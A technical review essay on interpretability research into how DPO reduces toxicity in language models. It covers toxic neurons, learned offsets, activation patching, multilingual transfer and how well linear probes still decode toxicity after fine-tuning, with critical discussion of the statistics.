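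That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most such comments are harmless. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained the same kind of probe on a multilingual model with 15,294 toxic and 144,277 harmless Jigsaw comments. Their probe also reached 94% accuracy, but calling every comment harmless would have scored about 90%. The probe's AUC on separate test comments was 0.862.

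Lee and colleagues then compared the probe's direction with every value vector in the network and kept the 128 most similar. To test whether these vectors affect what the model writes, they subtracted one at a time from the last hidden state during generation. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 lowered the toxicity score on the challenge prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. Both subtractions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

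DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. The team took sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and used GPT-2's most likely continuation as the preferred one. For the rejected one, they used PPLM and the same probe to steer the model towards toxic text. This gave 24,576 pairs, but training stopped after about 6,700 because the validation loss had stopped improving. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, with a perplexity of 23.3.

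The same probe therefore identified the toxic neurons and shaped the text that DPO trained the model to avoid. Its direction projects almost entirely onto obscenities, so the experiment may be less informative about threats or veiled hostility.

DPO mostly reordered the most likely next words. After "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the original model ranked a swear word first. After DPO, that word ranked third, behind "it" and "herself". After "Holy", the swear word dropped from first to fourth. The team also collected 295 prompts for which the original model produced this word and converted the hidden states at each layer into word probabilities. The feed-forward blocks raised the word's probability most, and after DPO they raised it far less.

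There was little evidence of such a change in the weights. The cosine similarities were above 0.99, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001 for every set of parameters except the vectors $u_w$, where it was below 0.001.

### The learned offset

To explain how such small changes could have this effect, Lee and colleagues fed the same text to both models and subtracted one hidden state from the other, just before the feed-forward block:

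$$\delta_\ell = h^{\text{mid}}_{\ell,\,\text{DPO}} - h^{\text{mid}}_{\ell,\,\text{GPT-2}}$$

They call this difference an offset. A neuron's activation is positive only when $k_i\cdot h$ is positive, so the hidden states that make it fire all lie on one side of a plane. At layer 19, the offset pointed in a similar direction across prompts and moved many hidden states out of the region where neuron 770 fires. They found similar shifts at layers 12, 13 and 18, which contain the next most toxic neurons.

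A neuron with only two inputs shows the effect. Let its key be $k = (1, 0)$, the hidden state $h = (2, 1)$ and the offset $\delta = (-2.5, 0)$:

$$k\cdot h = 2, \qquad \text{GELU}(2) \approx 1.95$$

$$k\cdot(h+\delta) = -0.5, \qquad \text{GELU}(-0.5) \approx -0.15$$

For a slur $w$ with $u_w\cdot v = 1$, the neuron multiplied the slur's weight by about 7.1 before DPO and multiplies it by about 0.86 after. Its key and value vectors have not changed. The second number in the hidden state is still 1, so any information stored there is intact. The offset in this example is larger than the hidden state only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

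The offset comes from changes to the earlier value vectors, most of which moved in the opposite direction. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation. Multiplying a value vector's change by this negative activation reverses its direction, so the change adds to the offset.

Many tiny contributions add up to a much larger shift. Layers 0 to 18 contain 77,824 neurons in total. Suppose 70,000 of them have an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.0001 directly against the offset. Together they shift the hidden state by 70,000 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.7. If the same small movements pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel and the total would be about 0.003. Comparing weights one at a time therefore reveals little about how far the hidden states have moved.

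Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are spread thinly because DPO penalizes drifting from the reference model. They contrast their result with experiments by Jain and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks without such a penalty and found localized changes in late layers. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in models and tasks, and Lee and colleagues did not test it by training a model without the penalty.

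The offset may also be particular to GPT-2. The team repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, where DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138. Llama-2's feed-forward blocks are gated, which means that each activation is a product of two factors:

$$m_i = \phi(k_i\cdot h)\,(g_i\cdot h)$$

Here $\phi$ is a function similar to GELU, and $g_i$ is another learned vector. If the first factor, the gate, is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing regardless of the second factor. After DPO, both factors were smaller for the most toxic neurons. The weights were again almost unchanged, but the earlier value vectors did not show the opposing movement found in GPT-2.

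A small change to a few weights brought the detoxified GPT-2 back to a toxicity score of 0.458, while comparable interventions on Llama-2 undid at most about half of the reduction. The GPT-2 result is strong evidence that the model's toxic vectors are still stored and usable after DPO. But Lee and colleagues trained their probes only on the original models and did not report the probes' accuracy after DPO, so their results don't show that a probe still works on a detoxified model.

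### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic neurons

If DPO worked mainly by suppressing toxic neurons, then suppressing those neurons directly should reduce toxicity nearly as much. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yushi Yang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tests this on four models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study, is a coauthor.

The team trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the same 24,576 pairs. They then used activation patching, running each original model with the activations of chosen neurons replaced by their average values in the detoxified model. These averages covered the challenge prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. Since everything else stayed as it was before DPO, any drop in toxicity came from the patched neurons and their effects on later layers.

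Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors most resembled the probe's direction reproduced 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Limiting the selection to neurons that visibly promote toxic words left 3 to 59 per model, and patching those reproduced 19.7% of the effect in GPT-2 and less than 2% in the other three models. An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, switched off the most toxic neurons and estimated the share at 31.8%. The share depends on the model and the intervention, but even the highest estimate leaves about two thirds of the effect unexplained.

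One reason is that many toxic neurons were barely active before DPO. Among the 100 GPT-2 neurons most aligned with toxicity, the majority had slightly negative average activations both before and after DPO.

To find the rest of the effect, the team measured how much each neuron pushes the residual stream along the probe's direction $w$, before and after training:

$$\Delta_i = \big(m_i^{\text{pre}}v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}}v_i^{\text{dpo}}\big)\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

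A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron now writes less toxicity. Between 52% and 58% of neurons changed this way, depending on the model, and nearly all the others changed in the opposite direction. These opposing changes mostly cancel, and DPO's effect is the remainder.

The neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ fall into four groups, according to the direction of their value vector and the sign of their activation before DPO:

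| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Effect before DPO | What DPO does to the activation | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Adds toxicity | Lowers it | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Subtracts toxicity | Makes it more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Subtracts toxicity | Raises it | 3.2% | 24.6% |
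| Away from toxicity | Negative | Adds toxicity | Brings it up towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The last row is the least intuitive. If a neuron has an activation of −0.2 and its value vector has a projection of −0.5 on the toxicity direction, the neuron adds 0.1 to the toxicity signal. Raising the activation to −0.1 halves that contribution. Neurons of this kind are the largest group in GPT-2, where about 87% of all neurons have negative average activations. Lee and colleagues had considered only the neurons in the first row.

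The team then patched all four groups at once. The toxicity scores, from Detoxify, were as follows:

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Four groups' share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 94% |
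| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 117% |

The combined effect matches or exceeds DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral. It falls slightly short in Llama (0.278 against 0.241 for DPO) and Gemma (0.260 against 0.245), although the text of *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* describes it as matching or exceeding DPO's. This patching also ties with steering with the probe in Gemma, at 0.260, although the text describes patching as consistently better. An appendix gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would not change the comparison.

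The patch doesn't fully reproduce DPO, even when it matches DPO's toxicity score. It includes only neurons that moved away from toxicity and leaves out the 42% to 48% that moved towards it, which probably explains how it can lower toxicity more than DPO does. Patching only the neurons that moved towards toxicity raised the toxicity score in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2. Patching the four groups hardly changed perplexity, but it reduced the overlap between the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations in all four models, from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2.

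The researchers also tried to imitate DPO without using any activations from the detoxified model. Within each group, they took the 55% of neurons most similar to the probe's direction and changed their activations by 1%, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, all lower than after DPO. In Llama it fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. Very small changes are evidently enough if they are spread across many neurons and all push toward lower toxicity.

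How far DPO shifted a neuron's activation was almost uncorrelated with how closely the neuron's value vector matched the probe (the correlation was between 0.001 and 0.004). A neuron's toxicity is therefore almost useless for predicting how much DPO changed its activation. Toxicity falls because of a slight imbalance among a very large number of small shifts.

This is consistent with how easily Lee and colleagues restored toxicity. Strengthening a few toxic neurons can make a model abusive again even if most of the earlier improvement came from elsewhere, just as a heater can warm a room that someone cooled by opening a window.

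Which neurons fall into each of the four groups depends on the choice of toxicity direction. In GPT-2, the team replaced the single probe direction with three directions extracted from the 128 most toxic value vectors. These directions roughly correspond to obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors then pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. Wehner and Fritz's ten probe directions agreed only weakly with one another, which suggests that a different probe could also sort many neurons differently. The finding that the effect is distributed is better supported than the makeup of any group, because it rests on patching and on the model's output.

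### Shared toxic neurons across 17 languages

Li and colleagues found that DPO training on English pairs also greatly reduces toxicity in other languages, which suggests that it does more than suppress particular English words. They trained several multilingual models on Lee and colleagues' English pairs and tested them with about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Russian.

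In mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, average toxicity probability across the languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. That is a worst-case measure, but the average toxicity of all continuations fell too, from 0.121 to 0.028. Perplexity rose from 18.7 to 23.7, so the continuations became somewhat less natural.

Larger models improved less. Llama-3-8B went from 64.2% to 20.1%, and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, from 56.8% to 23.2%. The team fine-tuned less than 2% of the parameters in these models, but all of mGPT's. That probably explains at least part of the difference, because a smaller model they trained both ways, BLOOM-1.7B, also stayed more toxic after the limited fine-tuning.

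To find the mechanism, Li and colleagues ranked mGPT's value vectors by their similarity to an English toxicity probe. Of the top 100, 36 belonged to neurons with positive average activations on English toxic prompts. Several of these vectors promote words for the same topic in many languages. One has words for sex in English, Spanish, Russian and Malay near the top of its list. The neurons also fired on toxic prompts in many of the other languages, and after DPO their activations fell in all 17. Each neuron has the same key and value vector in every language, which explains why it can react to abuse, and promote it, in several of them. Not all of the word lists are convincing, though. The team's own annotations give no toxic theme for at least ten of the 36 vectors, some of which promote single letters or word fragments.

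Li and colleagues also directly lowered the activations of all 36 neurons, a tiny fraction of mGPT's 196,608. Average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. This is compatible with the patching results, in which toxic neurons explained little of DPO's effect, because the two interventions differ in size. Patching changes activations only as much as DPO did, whereas Li and colleagues subtracted a chosen amount from each activation, which can be far more. Their result shows that these neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO lowers toxicity mainly through them.

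Transfer was weaker for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech than for languages closer to English. To measure how well each language's hidden states line up with English, the team took 200 translated prompts and checked how often a sentence's nearest English neighbour was its own translation. That rate correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity. But the four languages with the weakest transfer also had the least text in mGPT's training data, and with only 17 languages it is hard to separate the effect of alignment with English from the effect of the amount of training data.

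A toxicity direction that a probe learns from English comments should presumably carry over partly to other languages, especially those that align well with English. Li and colleagues did not test this. They report their probe's accuracy only on Jigsaw's comments, and only for the model before DPO.

### What these mechanisms predict for a probe

In the simplest version of the offset account, DPO adds the same vector to every hidden state at some layer. Neither a frozen nor a retrained probe would then lose any AUC at that layer, though the frozen probe's old threshold may no longer work.

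The two-input neuron shows why its activation can give the opposite impression. Suppose a toxic text has the hidden state (2, 1) and a harmless one has (0.5, 0), and DPO adds the offset (−2.5, 0) to both:

| | Toxic text | Harmless text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number of the hidden state, before | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| First number of the hidden state, after | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| The neuron's activation, before | 1.95 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
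| The neuron's activation, after | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

The hidden states are as far apart as before, so a probe on them can still distinguish the texts perfectly. The neuron's activation, however, barely differs between the texts. A researcher who measured only toxic neurons might conclude that the model no longer represented the difference between them.

The neuron's inactivity after DPO does affect later layers. Before DPO, the neuron added a large multiple of its value vector to the residual stream for the toxic text and a small one for the harmless text, which made toxicity easier to decode in later layers. DPO removes that extra separation. The toxicity signal should therefore be nearly intact in the layers below the toxic neurons and weaker in the layers above them. This fits Waldis and colleagues' finding that probe performance on Llama-2 fell most in the upper layers. The mechanism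 doesn't explain why their probes also recovered less information about input length.

There is reason to doubt that the offset is exactly constant. *MetaSteer* (2026), which proposes a new steering method, derives how DPO should move the final hidden state when the model chooses between a preferred token $a$ and a rejected token $b$. In the notation used here, the gap between their log-probabilities is

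$$\log p(a) - \log p(b) = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h_L$$

Moving $h_L$ along $u_a - u_b$ is the most direct way to widen the gap. This direction is fixed for a single pair of tokens. But replacing a swear word with "it" calls for a different direction from replacing a threat with an apology, and the formula does not require the two to agree. For whole replies, the result is exact only at the first token where the preferred and rejected replies differ. So although Lee and colleagues observed a consistent offset in GPT-2, the DPO loss does not guarantee one in other models.

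A looser version is that DPO moves hidden states mostly along one direction, but by different amounts for different texts. Raina (2025), in *D-STEER*, reports that a single direction dominates the changes in the upper layers, and concludes that DPO teaches models to act aligned without changing what they believe. If the new hidden state for text $x$ is $h' = h + a(x)\,d$, where $d$ is the shared direction and $a(x)$ the size of the shift, then a probe with direction $w$ gives

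$$w\cdot h' = w\cdot h + a(x)\,(w\cdot d)$$

A frozen probe's AUC falls if $w$ and $d$ point in roughly opposite directions and DPO shifts toxic texts further than harmless ones, because the two groups' scores move closer together. A retrained probe can avoid this loss by using a direction at right angles to $d$, for which the last term is zero. In GPT-2 medium, a change along one direction leaves 1,023 of the 1,024 dimensions untouched, and many different directions in hidden states can rank toxic text about equally well, so a retrained probe should lose little AUC.

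The evidence from Yang's team complicates this account. Small activation shifts across all neurons, about half of them towards toxicity, would change the hidden states along many directions at once. This could make toxicity harder for any probe to detect, and how much harder may depend on the model and the strength of training. But the shifts give no reason to expect AUC to fall to chance, since DPO neither removes the stored vectors nor trains against decodability.

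The patching study used a single frozen probe direction for each model and did not fit a new one after DPO, so, like the GPT-2 study, it does not test these predictions. Waldis and colleagues' probes of DPO-detoxified Llama and Aya models test them more directly.

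## Toxicity of the prompt and of the reply inside more than twenty models

The detoxified Llama and Aya models are one case study in a larger project. Waldis and colleagues used a method they call aligned probing, running more than 100,000 probing experiments on over 20 open models and comparing the results with the toxicity of the text the models wrote. Most of the models were not detoxified. This section covers those first, because interpreting any loss of the toxicity signal requires knowing what the signal does in a model that still has it.

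### Four scenarios

The team took 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and had each model continue every prompt 25 times. Perspective scored the prompts and the continuations for six attributes: general toxicity, profanity, insult, sexually explicit language, identity attack and threat. At every layer, the team averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the prompt and, separately, over the tokens of the reply. Two sets of hidden states and two toxicity scores give four combinations:

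| Scenario | Hidden states of | Probe predicts the toxicity of | Peak correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt | The prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | The reply | The prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | The reply | The reply | 0.72 |
| Backward | The prompt | The worst of the 25 replies | 0.67 |

The probes are linear regressions, newly trained for each model and layer. Their result is the Pearson correlation between the predicted score $\hat t$ and the actual score $t$:

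$$s = \frac{\text{cov}(\hat t, t)}{\sigma_{\hat t}\,\sigma_t}$$

Here cov is the covariance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise in a straight line with the actual scores and 0 if there is no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in the actual scores that the predictions account for, about 69% in the Input scenario and 45% in the Backward scenario. The peaks are averages over the six attributes and six pre-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo and OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v0.3.

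In the Forward scenario, the hidden states of a reply predict the toxicity of the prompt about as well as that of the reply itself. The signal for the prompt's toxicity takes six layers to exceed 0.60. Waldis and colleagues infer that the attention blocks gradually copy it from the prompt, which is plausible, since a token's hidden state in the first layers mostly reflects the token itself. But some of the signal could come from the wording of the reply. If a model answers insults with insults, a probe can predict the prompt's toxicity from the reply's, even if the attention blocks copy nothing from the prompt.

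The Backward scenario comes closest to a forecast, because the probe reads the prompt and predicts how toxic the worst reply will be. Much of its 0.67 may still come from the toxicity of the prompt. Toxic prompts produced far worse replies than harmless ones (an expected maximum toxicity of 0.61 against 0.25), so a probe that detected only whether the prompt was toxic would already predict the reply's toxicity fairly well. A fair baseline would be the correlation between the prompt's toxicity score and the toxicity of the worst reply. This correlation was 0.27 among toxic prompts and 0.40 among the others, but it must be higher across all prompts because the two groups differ so much.

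The team also concludes that models amplify toxicity more than people do. On toxic prompts, the models scored 0.61, which was 0.27 higher than the original human continuations. This comparison is unfair to the models because it compares the most toxic of 25 replies with a single human continuation. The conclusion that a toxic prompt makes toxic replies more likely doesn't depend on this comparison.

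### An early peak, and why threats look weaker

Across all six models combined, the toxicity signal peaks in the first third of the layers and then declines. The results also become less consistent in later layers. Correlations are similar at layers 1 and 23, but their standard deviation across 20 probes (four data splits with five random seeds each) is 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, trained their probe on the last layer and found the most toxic neurons of GPT-2 in its middle and upper layers. Waldis and colleagues wrote in an earlier submission that their findings challenge this view, but the published version presents them as an alternative perspective. The published description is better because a probe shows where toxicity can be decoded, while Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons that promote toxic words. Both findings can hold for the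 same model, which can detect an insult in layer 5 and make the next insult more likely in layer 19.

A peak this early also suggests that individual words supply much of the signal. Consistent with this, correlations are higher for general toxicity, which often depends on one explicit word, than for threats, which depend more on context. The signal for sexually explicit language peaks in lower layers, while the signal for identity attacks peaks around layer 7, after the attention blocks have had more chance to combine words. The team's shuffled-label control can't show whether the signal comes from individual words or from context.

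The weaker result for threats has a second possible cause. The average prompt scored 0.19 for general toxicity, 0.12 for profanity and only 0.04 for threat, so the threat scores probably vary less, and a correlation falls when the scores it must predict lie close together. Suppose a probe's prediction is the true score plus an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Then

$$s = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

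A probe with an error of 0.15 has a correlation of 0.80 with the true scores if their standard deviation is 0.2, but 0.55 if it is 0.1. Waldis and colleagues take the lower correlation for replies (0.72, compared with 0.83 for prompts) as a sign that models represent the toxicity of their own output less well, but the gap could also reflect a narrower spread of toxicity scores among the replies.

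### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning trains a pre-trained model to follow requests. Reducing toxicity is seldom its main goal, but it does so considerably. Across the instruction-tuned versions of the same six models, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.62 to 0.33 on toxic prompts and from 0.25 to 0.09 on the others. Some of the replies contain harmless stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant". When the team excluded these replies, toxicity rose slightly but stayed below that of the pre-trained models.

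The hidden states gained information about the toxicity of the prompt and lost information about the toxicity of the reply. Both changes were clearest in the upper layers and in the Forward and Backward scenarios. The pre-trained and instruction-tuned models differed more on threats and insults than on attributes that depend on single words.

A safer model might encode more about abuse in its input because it has to respond to abuse differently from other text. Pre-training teaches a model to predict what comes next in human text, and an insult is often followed by more abuse. A model that replies calmly to the insult but continues a harmless sentence as usual must have different hidden states for the two. The replies are consistent with this: among toxic prompts, the correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the worst reply fell from 0.29 to 0.11 with instruction tuning,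 so more abusive prompts no longer led to much more abusive replies.

However, a model can also be polite without internally distinguishing abusive prompts from harmless ones, if training makes swear words unlikely after every prompt. Whether safety relies on this distinction therefore depends on how training made the model safe.

### Less toxic models encode more about the prompt

Waldis and colleagues then compared the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of all six models. In the Forward scenario, models that were less toxic on toxic prompts encoded more about the prompt's toxicity in the hidden states of their replies, with a correlation of −0.89 between model toxicity and encoded information. In the Backward scenario, less toxic models encoded less about the toxicity of the coming reply, with a correlation of 0.71.

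Both correlations rest on 12 models that fall into two separate groups. On toxic prompts, the pre-trained models score between 0.58 and 0.63 and the instruction-tuned ones between 0.21 and 0.42. A variable that is 1 for instruction-tuned models and 0 for the others correlates with these scores at −0.94, without using the hidden states. Anything that instruction tuning reliably increases would therefore correlate strongly with low toxicity, whether or not it helps lower it.

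Comparisons within a group would be more informative, but the pre-trained models hardly differ in toxicity. OLMo fits the pattern, with the lowest score (0.58) and a strong, consistent toxicity signal. Llama-2 doesn't fit, because it encodes toxicity less strongly than Llama-3 but has the same score (0.63).

The two correlations also have more mundane explanations. An instruction-tuned model may refuse abusive prompts and continue harmless ones normally. A probe on the reply could then identify the abusive prompts by detecting refusals, and strong Forward encoding would be a consequence of safe behaviour rather than its cause. Removing the refusals before training the probes would test this. In the Backward case, a model that rarely writes toxic text has worst-reply scores that vary little, which by the formula for $s$ is enough to lower the correlation.

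The −0.89 correlation is across models, but when the same study compared the six attributes instead, it found that models were more toxic on the attributes they encoded more strongly, with correlations of up to 0.81 in the Input scenario, 0.77 in Forward and Output, and 0.69 in Backward. Both patterns can hold at once. Profanity is easy to detect and easy to repeat, so within any model it scores higher than threats on both encoding strength and toxicity. Instruction tuning can still strengthen the encoding of profanity and threats while making the model less likely to produce either. Neither correlation establishes what causes toxicity.

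### Skipping a layer of OLMo

To test for a causal effect, Waldis and colleagues ran the pre-trained OLMo model with one layer skipped at a time, leaving out both of the vectors that layer would add to the residual stream. They tested layers 2 to 10, where the toxicity signal is especially strong. Expected maximum toxicity rose by an average of 2.0 points, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. Skipping layer 7 raised it by 6.2 points, while skipping one of the other eight layers raised it by about 1.5 points on average. Profanity rose most, by up to 16.0 points, and threats barely increased. Waldis and colleagues conclude that information about input toxicity causally helps models write less toxic text.

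The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that the early layers of OLMo somehow keep toxicity down. Skipping a layer removes everything it contributes, including whatever it computes about grammar, topic and the relations between words. The later layers then receive hidden states unlike any they received in training. A model damaged this way may repeat more words from the prompt, which would raise profanity after profane prompts even if the missing layer had nothing to do with toxicity.

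It is also unclear how much toxicity information skipping layer 7 removes. The residual stream still contains everything layers 1 to 6 wrote to it, and the toxicity signal is already strong before layer 7. A probe on the later layers might still classify the prompts nearly as well as before.

Three additions would make the test much stronger:

- Skip some upper layers, where the toxicity signal is weaker. If toxicity rises just as much, the signal is probably not the reason.
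- Measure perplexity after each skip, and compare layers whose removal does similar damage to the model's general ability.
- Remove only the directions from which a probe can read input toxicity, as in amnesic probing.

Even a successful version would apply only to a pre-trained model. OLMo had not been detoxified, and training can change which information a model uses to generate text.

### Three models after DPO

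For their detoxification case study, Waldis and colleagues used three models that Li and colleagues had trained with DPO on English pairs. Toxicity fell by about half in each:

| Model | Toxic prompts, before | Toxic prompts, after | Other prompts, before | Other prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Aya-23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

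Aya-23 started lower because it was already instruction-tuned. On toxic prompts, Meta's chat version of Llama-2 scores 0.21 and its instruction-tuned Llama-3 scores 0.38, so DPO on about 25,000 pairs reduced toxicity roughly as much as far broader training did.

New probes on the detoxified models recovered less about toxicity in all four scenarios and at every layer, with the largest losses in the upper layers. Waldis and colleagues call the loss "substantial" but plot it only as curves, without giving a number. The size matters because a probe that fell from 0.83 to 0.75 would still work well, but one that fell to 0.30 would be of little use.

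The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, and the toxicity scores of that text probably varied less. Some drop in correlation was therefore to be expected in the Output and Backward scenarios, regardless of any change in the hidden states. In the Input scenario, the prompts and their toxicity scores were the same before and after DPO, so a lower correlation must come from the hidden states or from how well the probes could be fitted to them.

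This is evidence against the view that DPO removes nothing and only shifts the hidden states so that they no longer activate the toxic neurons. If DPO only added a constant offset to a layer's hidden states, a newly trained probe would be as accurate there as before. The finding is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result that the toxic value vectors remain in the weights, since a model can keep those vectors while its hidden states contain less information about the prompt.

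The probes' training settings remain a possible explanation. The team trained every probe with the same learning rate, the same dropout (randomly ignoring a fifth of the inputs during training) and at most 20 passes over the data. These settings could suit the detoxified models less well if DPO changed the scale of the hidden states or spread the toxicity signal more unevenly over their dimensions. The probes would then perform worse even though the information was still linearly decodable. Rescaling the hidden states and tuning the settings separately for each model would test this.

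Ordinary disturbances are a less likely cause of the loss. Storing OLMo's weights with four bits of precision hardly affected its probe results or its toxicity, so the low-precision format that Li and colleagues used during training probably does not explain it. Rewording the instruction given to instruction-tuned models changed the correlation by only about 0.001 in the Input scenario and 0.02 in the Output scenario. OLMo's correlations were also close to their final values after 100,000 steps of pre-training. Longer fine-tuning is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes over the pairs for these models, while Lee and colleagues stopped partway through the first, so the hidden states may have changed more.

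The case study is also evidence against the view that DPO removes toxicity in particular. Probes for the number of words in the prompt became substantially worse too, although length is unrelated to toxicity. The models' output also suggests a broad change. In Li and colleagues' tests across 17 languages, perplexity rose from 14.3 to 17.0 in Llama-2, from 16.3 to 19.9 in Llama-3 and from 15.8 to 18.3 in Aya-23. The replies became more repetitive as well, with the proportion of distinct word pairs in Aya-23 falling from 0.78 to 0.66.

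Changing a model broadly does not necessarily cause broad damage. A fourth model, BLOOM-7.1B, performed about as well after DPO as before on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning in four languages. The probing study did not include this model, so it is unknown whether its hidden states lost information.

Length is also only one control. If the correlation for toxicity fell by 0.20 and the one for length by 0.18, the loss would be almost entirely general. If the correlation for length fell by only 0.05, most of the loss would be specific to toxicity or to meaning more widely. Probes for topic and sentiment on the same prompts could show which.

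The case study also weakens the team's claim that encoding more about the prompt's toxicity makes a model less toxic. After DPO, the models encode less about it, yet they are about half as toxic as before. Llama-2 after DPO scores 0.33 on toxic prompts, the same as the average instruction-tuned model, although DPO weakened the input signal and instruction tuning strengthened it. Recognizing abuse may be one way for a model to avoid writing it, but the DPO models became less toxic without a stronger input signal.

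The difference may come from the training data. The prompts in the DPO pairs came from Wikipedia, so a model could lower its loss by making toxic words less likely everywhere, and training did not reward it for distinguishing abusive prompts from harmless ones. Instruction tuning may reward that distinction, because it often includes hostile or harmful requests that call for a different kind of answer. Wehner and Fritz used hostile comments as prompts, which may be one reason their retrained probes performed well. Training two copies of one model with DPO, one on neutral prompts and one on abusive prompts, would isolate the effect of the prompts.

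## Probe accuracy after different kinds of fine-tuning

Wehner and Fritz used DPO to train three versions of one model on replies to the same hostile comments. The only difference was whether a text classifier, one probe or ten probes ranked the replies. All three versions became less toxic by fairly similar amounts, but new probes could decode toxicity much more accurately from some versions than from others.

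### Three ways to rank the replies

The experiments started from the pre-trained Gemma-3-1B because the instruction-tuned version rarely writes toxic replies. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments. Each DPO pair used the reply with the lowest toxicity score as the preferred one and the reply with the highest as the rejected one. The scores came from the Detoxify classifier for the first version of the fine-tuned model, from a probe on layer 20 for the second, and from the average of ten such probes for the third. Training used about 7,000 pairs and, in each version, updated only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen weights.

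The original model's toxicity rate was 0.23. After DPO, the results were as follows:

| Replies ranked by | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 37 in every version, so the classifier version does not seem to be more damaged overall than the others. Wehner and Fritz elsewhere describe AUCs of 0.957 to 0.973 as near the baseline, so by that standard 0.770 is a large drop, while 0.992 is not a drop.

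They argue that when a probe ranks the replies, the model has to use the features the probe reads to distinguish preferred from rejected replies, so training favors keeping those features. In their view, ranking with a classifier does not have this effect because the model has no access to the representations behind the classifier's judgments.

But in all three versions the model trains only on pairs of texts, and the probe only decides which text is preferred. A weaker version of the idea is still plausible. Pairs picked by a probe differ in a way the hidden states already express, so DPO can lower its loss by reusing an existing feature. The classifier's pairs may differ in ways the model represents less cleanly, and learning them could disturb the hidden states more. The choice of ranker can't have mattered much, though, if the classifier and the probes usually picked the same pairs, because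 the three training sets would then have been almost identical.

### How much could be chance

Each toxicity rate comes from 100 replies, so its standard error is 0.03 to 0.04. The gap between 0.11 and 0.15 is four replies, which could easily be due to chance. Even the fall from 0.23 to 0.15 is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference, if the two samples are independent.

The AUCs have a similar problem because so few of the replies are toxic. For an AUC of $A$ measured on $n_+$ toxic and $n_-$ harmless replies, a common approximation of the standard error is

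$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Here $Q_1$ estimates how often two random toxic replies both outscore one harmless reply, and $Q_2$ how often one toxic reply outscores two harmless ones. With 11 toxic replies, 89 harmless ones and an AUC of 0.77, the standard error is 0.086.

Wehner and Fritz give 100 as the number of prompts for the toxicity rate, but they give no size for the AUC test set. Their data included a test split of about 1,000 prompts, so both sizes are worth calculating:

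| Replies ranked by | Retrained AUC | Standard error with 100 replies | Standard error with 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.770 | 0.086 | 0.027 |
| One probe | 0.926 | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| Ten probes | 0.992 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

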